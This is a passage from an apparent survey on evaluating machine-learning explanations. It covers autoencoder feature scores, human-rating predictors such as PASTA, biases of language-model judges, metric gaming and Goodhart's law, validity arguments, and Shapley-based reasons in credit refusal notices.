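Heap and colleagues used these scores to compare trained and random networks, as researchers had done with saliency maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they compared the trained version, several versions with random weights, and a control in which every word got new random numbers each time it appeared. The 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 described 100 features per autoencoder and did the fuzzing test.

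In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

The scores for the random networks may be accurate. A random network turns the same word into similar activity each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to that word. In one random network, the three strongest examples of a feature all contained "tasks". Llama described the feature as nouns for tasks, responsibilities or jobs, which makes it sound like a concept. Random texts would rarely reveal the difference between a feature for the word and one for the concept, because few of them mention responsibilities or jobs.

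Heap and colleagues measured how much a feature depends on a single word by calculating the entropy of its activations across words, which is low if one word accounts for most of the activation. The entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models and was generally lower in the random ones. Some features of the trained model had both high entropy and a high score, so a simple description correctly covered many different words. That combination is better evidence of a learned concept than the score alone, though Heap and colleagues caution that entropy doesn't directly measure how abstract a feature is.

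Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder contains the pattern each feature adds to the reconstruction. When the researchers forced the decoder's patterns to stay close to random starting values, the descriptions scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder.

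This result is less damaging than it looks. The description score tests when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder was still trained without restriction. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The score therefore responded to changes in the encoder but gave almost no information about whether the decoder had learned meaningful patterns.

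Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use concepts labelled by people instead of model-written descriptions. They match the features of image models to these concepts, then change one attribute of an image and check whether the matching feature responds selectively and in the expected direction. This test can't evaluate a feature if nobody has labelled the concept it represents.

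### A score trained on people's ratings

Researchers can also train a model to predict how people would rate explanations. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) did this with PASTA in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. They had 24 people rate explanations of image classifiers from 20 XAI methods, which produced about 633,000 ratings. Raters answered six questions, including whether the explanation matched how they would explain the predicted class, whether it was trustworthy and whether it was easy to understand.

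To compute the PASTA score, an encoder trained on images and text converts a picture with its heat map into a list of numbers. A small network then uses this list and the class label to predict the most common of five people's ratings. For explanations made of concepts instead of heat maps, the encoder takes a sentence listing the concepts as input.

On images and methods that were not in the training data, the best version had a rank correlation of 0.50 with people's answers to the question about how they would explain the class, and only 0.25 with their answers on ease of understanding. A single rater's correlations with the most common rating were 0.84 and 0.72, respectively. These human figures are somewhat inflated because the rater's own answer was one of the five that determined the most common rating, but the gap is still large.

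Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared PASTA with an earlier benchmark of three methods and called the rankings consistent. Guided backpropagation came last in both rankings, but a different method came first in each.

PASTA's scores are based on human ratings, which reflect plausibility. The scoring network doesn't use the classifier, so it can't detect when a plausible map is false. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that the score may reproduce the raters' biases. The raters preferred heat maps to lists of concepts on most questions, and the score tends to be higher for large heat maps.

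An experiment with RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image to find out which ones matter, shows what happens when researchers optimize for such a score. Kazmierczak and colleagues weighted RISE's masks by a mixture of the PASTA score and the classifier's output:

weight = λ × PASTA score + (1 − λ) × classifier's output

The method is ordinary RISE when λ = 0. When λ = 1, it uses only the predicted human rating, and the resulting maps highlighted invented regions and left out other regions.

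In another experiment, they used PASTA to pick the best-rated map for each image. The average faithfulness correlation was 0.063 for the chosen maps and 0.058 across all methods. They conclude that PASTA can make explanations more appealing without making them less faithful. But both values are close to zero on a scale that goes up to 1, so the explanations had little faithfulness to lose in the first place.

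### Agreement between model judges and people

Recent studies often report that language models' scores agree closely with people's, but usually on whether a description fits or sounds right. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of 40 descriptions of learned features. An automatic score matched one researcher's judgement of whether a description deserved at least 4 points in 38 cases, and the other's in 37. The researchers also agreed well with each other (kappa 0.84). This is good evidence that the score can replace these two people as judges of plausibility, but it is not evidence that the descriptions are faithful.

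*C2R* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to predict whether features would activate on new texts, and reports that its predictions matched people's answers 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. If both figures describe the same yes-or-no answers, and "yes" was equally common in GPT-5-mini's answers and people's, the rarer answer made up about 5% of the total. A judge that always gave the more common answer would then have matched people about 95% of the time, so the correlation is more informative than the match rate.

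Agreement with people matters more for ratings than for simulation, because a rating can only be checked against people's ratings, while a simulated user's predictions can be checked against the explained model's outputs. But a simulation score measures only how well a language model can predict those outputs from an explanation. Kim and colleagues did not have people make the same predictions, and they note that such a study is needed to find out whether FAX's gains would improve human understanding.

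Language models that grade chatbots' answers are known to favour long answers, answers in a certain position and text they wrote themselves. The last bias is a particular concern when one model both writes and scores the explanations, as in the Crafter experiments. Kim and colleagues checked their results with a second evaluator, and *C2R* also used a second judge, but in each case the second model came from the same family as the first, so the two may share a bias.

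A researcher can check whether a judge prefers longer explanations by adding sentences that contain no information about the explained model. The rating shouldn't rise. A researcher can also test the same explanation on a different model, for example by using an explanation of the diamond-seeking policy to simulate the policy that avoids attacking monsters. If simulation accuracy stays the same, the evaluator is probably relying on general knowledge of the game, or on claims that are true of both policies.

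## Two uses of a metric: measuring a property and supporting a broader claim

Suppose a researcher tests an explanation method on 200 newsgroup posts and finds that removing the five words it ranks highest lowers the classifier's probability for the class it chose by 0.4 on average. The researcher can report this simply as a measurement of how the classifier responds to certain deletions, and can use it to compare two methods. The researcher can also use it to support the claim that the explanations are good, but that claim requires several further premises, most of them about things the test did not measure.

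### What the number needs as a measure

Nobody could reproduce the 0.4 from that sentence alone. The program may have deleted the words or replaced them with others. If "Posting" occurs three times in a post, it may count as one feature or as three. Five words are a quarter of a 20-word post but 1% of a 500-word post. The researcher has to settle these questions in a written protocol before running the comparison, because it's easy to settle them later in favour of one method.

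The number also needs a baseline. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) scored explanations of a movie-review classifier, including random explanations, that each highlighted 10% of the text. The table gives sufficiency with its usual sign, the opposite of the paper's. Attention is a set of weights that a network uses to combine information from different words.

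| Source of the highlighted words | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.06 |

A sufficiency score of 0.08 is worse than the 0.06 that random words got, since lower is better, even though 0.08 looks excellent on its own. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) proposes a way to estimate how an explanation's score compares with those of the other possible explanations, using less computation than scoring a large sample of them.

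An average can hide variation too. A mean fall of 0.4 could come from falls of about 0.4 on every post, or from falls of 0.8 on half of the posts and none on the other half. In the second case, the 95% confidence interval for the mean would be narrow, about 0.34 to 0.46, even though no post had a fall near 0.4. A histogram of the 200 falls would show the two groups.

With a definition, a baseline, a measure of spread and a fixed protocol, the number is useful for comparing methods on the same classifier and the same posts. It can also help a team track one method over time, but retraining the classifier can make the comparison misleading, because the fall in probability can't be larger than the original probability. If the typical probability drops from 0.95 to 0.70, the largest possible fall drops too, and the explanations may appear to have become worse when only the classifier's confidence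 has changed.

### When the score becomes the target

Researchers also use scores to pick the best system or to train a model. The score can then rise without any improvement in the quality it was meant to measure.

HotpotQA is a question-answering dataset. A system receives a question and parts of ten Wikipedia articles, and returns an answer and the sentences that support it. A public leaderboard ranks the systems by a single number, joint F1, which is calculated from the precision and recall of the answer multiplied by those of the supporting sentences. For a question about the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi, one system gave the right answer but returned only one of the two correct sentences, plus an irrelevant one, so its joint F1 was 0.5. A system with perfect sentences and a half-right answer could also get 0.5, so the ranking can't distinguish a problem with the explanation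 from a problem with the answer.

In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) tested whether the leaderboard's scores reflect what users think. They had 75 online workers rate the output of ten real systems and five artificial ones, such as one that paired correct answers with random sentences. Each worker saw 25 questions from one system and rated, among other things, whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct. Most correlations between computed scores and ratings were below 0.5. A factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, grouped ratings of the answer's correctness with the computed answer scores but did not group joint F1 with any of the human ratings.

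The correlations also changed over time, falling from moderately positive to weak and even negative across successive 12-month windows of submissions. Schuff and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They may be right, but their evidence is thin. With only ten real systems, a window can't contain many. Five systems form ten pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes Kendall's tau, the correlation they used, by 0.2. Later systems may also have had more similar scores, which would weaken the correlation even if nobody had optimized for joint F1.

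Hsia and colleagues provide stronger evidence that scores can rise without better explanations, because they raised the scores deliberately. They wrapped a classifier in a program that detects whether its input is a whole review, only the highlighted words, or the review without those words. The program passes whole reviews to the original classifier, so the predictions and explanations stay essentially the same. For the predicted class, it returns a probability of 1 when it detects only the highlighted words and 0 when it detects the remaining text.

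Comprehensiveness for the attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89. With the same trick, random highlights scored 0.65, while LIME scored 0.38 without it. The calculation is correct in each case, since the new system does change its answer when the highlighted words are removed. But this describes its behaviour on reviews with words missing, and users want to know how it behaves on complete reviews. The experiment shows that the score can improve greatly with no change in the explanations. It doesn't show that published improvements arose this way, since nobody would build such a program by accident.

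Training can produce a less obvious version of the problem, without any intention to cheat. Luengo and Herrera (2025), in *X-SHIELD*, argue that once researchers have metrics for the quality of explanations, they should build that quality into the training of models. Their method uses explanations to find the features that matter least to the model, hides those features during training, and adds a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

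cost = prediction error + penalty

The penalty trains the model to work without the hidden features. Luengo and Herrera report that the penalty improved both performance and explainability on benchmark datasets.

This kind of training can make an explanation true. If the method wrongly ranks a patient's age as unimportant, training hides the age and the model learns to ignore it. A test that deletes low-ranked features will then give a better score, and that score will be accurate for the new model. But it isn't evidence that the method can explain models trained in the ordinary way, or that the model should have ignored age. Researchers who train towards one metric should therefore evaluate the result with another, just as they evaluate a classifier on held-out data.

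### From the score to "these explanations are good"

Schools face the same problem with tests. A pupil's arithmetic mark describes their performance on forty questions, but the school may use it to decide who joins an advanced class. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) sets out an argument-based account in which validity is a property of a particular interpretation or use of the scores, not of the test. Anyone who proposes an interpretation or use has to state the inferences that lead from the scores to the conclusion (the *interpretation/use argument*) and then examine whether they hold (the *validity argument*).

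Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this account to the scores of machine-learning models. They express it as a formula:

M ∧ A → I

A measurement, together with a set of assumptions, implies a broader inference. Researchers who publish explanation metrics often report the measurement and the inference but leave readers to guess the assumptions. The recommended practice is to state the intended inference, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each one, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

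Suppose a developer wants explanations that reveal the classifier's shortcuts, such as its reliance on "Posting", before its release. The argument from the metric's value of 0.4 to a decision about using the method has five links, adapted from Kane's account.

| Link | Premise | Evidence that bears on it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation to score | The program calculates what the definition states | Repeated runs, a second program, small cases solved by hand | A programming error, or a result that depends on the random draw |
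| Score to property | A larger fall means a more faithful explanation | Models with known workings, random baselines, other ways of removing words | The classifier reacts to damaged text, whichever words are missing |
| Tested cases to other cases | Other posts would give similar results | Random samples, results for subgroups, deliberately different posts | The developer tuned the method on these posts, or they share an unusual feature |
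| Property to quality for a purpose | The purpose needs faithfulness, and the explanations have whatever else it needs | Studies of users' needs, experiments with the intended users | Users misread the explanations, or need something that the metric doesn't cover |
| Quality to a decision | Using the explanations is better than the alternatives | Trials in real use, estimates of costs and harms | A cheaper check finds the same faults, or the explanations cause harm |

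An error in the first link can be hard to notice because the wrong number may look reasonable. Suppose the classifier gives a post a probability of 0.9 for atheism, and 0.2 after the deletions. The correct fall is 0.7. A program that switches to whichever class is most probable after the deletions would use the 0.8 for Christianity instead and report a fall of 0.1. Calculating two or three cases by hand would reveal the mistake.

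The developer should define the property that the score measures as narrowly as possible. If the output falls when the highlighted words are deleted, that is evidence that the output depends on those words, but not that they are enough to produce it on their own. Even this narrow claim fails for the program that recognizes damaged reviews, because that program responds to the damage rather than to the loss of those particular words.

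Generalizing from the tested cases to other cases is partly a statistical inference. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together are sufficient for this inference: the test data are independent of the model, they are random draws from the population of interest, and there are enough of them. For explanations, the data also have to be independent of any tuning of the explanation method. Weaker versions of the conditions can suffice, but they often require a larger sample.

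Random sampling still doesn't settle what the population is. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, draws on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle that the same observations always fit several incompatible generalizations. If all 200 posts have email headers, the result fits both the claim that the method works on newsgroup posts and the claim that it works on posts with headers. Another thousand posts with headers would fit both claims equally well. The developer could strip the headers from some posts and repeat the test, which might show that the method had been picking out almost only header words.

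The link between a property and an explanation's quality for a given purpose probably gets the least attention. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 XAI experts and 32 people with investing experience to rate how important 12 properties of explanations are for different purposes. The table shows the average ratings across both groups for four of them, on a scale from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important).

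| Property | Finding out what the AI can do | Making a decision with the AI | Auditing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Compactness | 3.58 | 3.09 | 2.84 |

Faithfulness is rated near the top for all three purposes, which supports using it as a general requirement. But a method that leaves out most of the model's behaviour could be fine for making a decision and inadequate for an audit. The ratings are opinions about imagined situations, so they are evidence of what people think they need. Whether faithful explanations help them is a separate question, as Baer and colleagues' experiment showed.

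At the last link, the developer needs to know about the alternatives to explanations. Even excellent explanations may not be worth producing if the developer can find the same shortcuts in an hour by searching the training data for words that occur almost only in one class. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that support for what a score means and support for using it are separate concerns, and that testing specialists have caused confusion by calling both "validity". For example, a faithful explanation of a fraud detector could teach fraudsters how to avoid it, and the developer could decide not to publish it for that reason without doubting its faithfulness.

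Reynolds points out that two well-supported inferences don't necessarily combine into one argument. One study might show that a method gets high deletion scores on newsgroup posts, and another that doctors make better diagnoses with "faithful" explanations of X-rays. If the second study measured faithfulness by overlap with a known tumour, "faithful" means something different in each study, and together they provide no evidence about whether the newsgroup method would help doctors.

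Even when the premises fit together, doubts about them accumulate. Someone who is 90% sure of each of the five premises, given the ones before it, can be only 59% sure of all five (0.9⁵ = 0.59). More evidence for the strongest premise adds little. Raising confidence in the first premise from 90% to 100% would raise the total only to 66%, and a new sample of 10,000 posts would provide no evidence for the premise about users.

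### Why a bad score can refute what a good score can't establish

If explanations are good for finding shortcuts, they must at least pick out words the classifier depends on. Suppose deleting an explanation's top five words lowers the probability by 0.02, while deleting five random words lowers it by 0.05. The developer then has to give up the claim or find a fault in the test. If deleting the top five had lowered the probability by 0.4, the result would have been consistent with the claim but would not have established it, because the explanations might still be unreadable or work only on posts with headers.

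The asymmetry arises because a broad claim implies many narrower ones. Someone has to support all of them to establish the broad claim, but can refute it by showing that one is false. The developer who gets the 0.02 can therefore refute the claim without knowing what users need besides faithfulness or what the alternatives cost.

A refutation still depends on the early links. If a post contains twenty religious words, deleting any five leaves fifteen, and the probability may hardly change even if the explanation is faithful. A random baseline would also score low, so two low scores are a sign that the test is uninformative, and deleting more words would help. The claim must also require the property being measured. Very poor faithfulness scores would refute the claim that Jacovi and Goldberg's fictional comma-highlighting system explains its model, but not the claim that it helps users.

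### When more metrics add support

Good results on five metrics are stronger evidence than a good result on one if the metrics are unlikely to all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each of two metrics gives a good score to 20% of unfaithful explanations. If their errors are independent, only 4% of unfaithful explanations will get a good score on both. If the metrics share a weakness and give good scores to the same unfaithful explanations, 20% will still get a good score on both.

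Shanklin and colleagues sort the eight metrics they analyse into three groups by the claim each metric tests. Comprehensiveness, AOPC and the prediction gap on important features form one group because all three test whether disturbing the top features changes the score. A good result on AOPC therefore adds little evidence to a good result on comprehensiveness, whereas sufficiency tests a different claim.

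But even these two share the assumption that the model's response to an incomplete text shows something about its response to a complete one. Hsia and colleagues' program exploited this assumption to improve both scores for random highlights, raising comprehensiveness from 0.01 to 0.65 and lowering sufficiency from 0.06 to −0.12.

The EVAL-X metrics avoid this weakness. They measure how well a separate model, trained on texts with random gaps, can predict the label from the explanation alone. The program's trick wouldn't affect them, since it changes neither the explanation nor the separate model. However, Hsia and colleagues show that explanations can get optimal scores on these metrics just by encoding the label. For example, a method could return a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. This method would score poorly on comprehensiveness, because deleting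 a comma would rarely affect an ordinary classifier that reads the whole review. Good results on both EVAL-X and comprehensiveness are therefore better evidence than good results on three deletion metrics.

Metrics can also share a weakness in their data. If they all use the same 200 posts, none can show that the result holds for posts without headers. A check on a model whose workings are known, or an experiment in which people predict the model's output, adds more evidence than another score from the same deletions.

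### Reasons for refusing a loan

US law gives an unusually definite purpose to one kind of explanation, the notice that tells a rejected loan applicant the principal reasons for the decision. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The creditor may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that the duty applies equally to complex algorithms. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the Bureau withdrew this guidance in 2025, but the duty itself remains, even after a 2026 change to Regulation B.

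Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe the Wells Fargo procedure for selecting the reasons, for which the bank later filed a patent application. A model estimates the probability p that an applicant will default, and the bank refuses the loan if p is above a threshold. The procedure uses the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which rise with p:

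1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Start with the reference profile and switch one factor at a time to the applicant's value, recording how much the log-odds change at each step.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of the factors (three factors have six orders).
4. Average the changes for each factor. This is its share of the difference, known as its *baseline Shapley value*.
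5. Name the factors with the largest shares as the principal reasons.

The shares add up exactly to the difference between the applicant and the reference. Shanklin and colleagues also prove that selecting the largest shares is equivalent to maximizing a version of faithfulness correlation, so a notice selected this way always gets the best possible score on that metric among notices of the same length. The score can't be independent evidence that the notice gives the principal reasons, because it follows from how the bank selected them. The argument for that claim has to come from the purpose of the notice.

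The choice of reference profile can change the main reason. Suppose the log-odds rise by 0.04 for each percentage point of available credit the applicant uses and by 0.5 for each missed payment. The applicant uses 60% and has missed two payments.

| Reference profile | Share of credit use | Share of missed payments | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just qualifies: uses 50%, none missed | 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | Missed payments |
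| Very strong: uses 10%, none missed | 0.04 × 50 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | Credit use |

Nair and colleagues' method works with any reference. They note that values at or near the maximum are commonly used, but consider percentiles such as the median arguably more reasonable. They also discuss using the closest profile that the model would approve, which would show the applicant the smallest changes needed. However, the boundary between approval and refusal is itself an estimate, and a different reference for each applicant may be hard to explain to customers.

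Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the threshold because the notice has to explain why the bank refused the loan instead of approving it and show applicants where they fell short. They also cite an example in the official interpretation that compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. This example is less convincing than the argument from the notice's purpose, because the interpretation also gives another that compares the applicant with the average of *all* applicants. The regulation therefore allows a reference near the threshold but doesn't require one.

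The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has an effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Baseline Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improves |
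|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The procedure gives each of the two interacting factors half of their joint effect, because adding one raises the log-odds by 4 if the other is already present and by 0 if it isn't. A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, but lowering credit use would help this applicant more than fixing either one. If the credit use figure in the applicant's file were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

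Ranking factors by their individual effects isn't a general solution. Suppose instead that the model adds 4 if *either* the history is short or credit use is high. For an applicant with both problems, improving one alone would change nothing, so neither would count as a reason, although together they add 4. The procedure gives each factor 2 here too. The same shares can therefore describe an applicant who needs to fix only one problem and an applicant who has to fix both. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. A bank that ranks reasons by their shares needs a justification other than the fact that the shares add up correctly.

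The notice is also hard to word when a factor combines several fields. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) observes that a large share for revolving credit, such as credit cards, doesn't show whether the problem was high use, a high balance or a low limit. These call for different actions, and the applicant can't do much about a low limit. Nair and colleagues also note that a person guided by the model may make the final decision. If a loan officer refused the application for some other reason, even a perfect explanation of the model would give the wrong reasons for the refusal.

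### The case for standard metrics

If every team chooses metrics to suit its own purpose, nobody can compare the results. Luengo and Herrera see the lack of a standard way to evaluate explanations as a major problem. They accept that explanations should be meaningful to people, but argue that an objective comparison needs a quantitative measure.

The history of AI offers some support for this view. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that in 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. The US defence research agency DARPA, which funded much of this work, had trouble judging whether its projects were making progress. In the late 1980s it began to set fixed tasks with public training data and to test everyone's systems on unseen data. Such shared tests later became the main way to evaluate machine-learning models.

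Freedom to choose a metric also makes it easier to select for a favorable result. A bank could pick the reference profile and treatment of interactions that give the least embarrassing reasons, and a researcher with eight metrics can usually find one on which a new method scores best. A standard protocol makes both kinds of selection harder.

The analogy with DARPA's tasks fails because explanations of large neural networks rarely have known correct answers. A test of image classifiers has labels, so a higher score means more correct answers. Without known answers, a standard metric for explanations could lead the whole field to optimize the wrong thing. Hsia and colleagues don't conclude from their results that the search for good metrics is hopeless, and they point to differential privacy, a mathematical definition of privacy that emerged after years of rival proposals.

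Until something similar exists for faithfulness, standard metrics are best used only to compare methods under the same conditions. Schuff and colleagues recommend reporting several scores separately. A team that also wants to claim its explanations are good for some purpose could add a test for that purpose and publish the protocol before running the test. Other teams could still compare the standard scores, and the team could not choose its additional test after seeing which one gave the best result.
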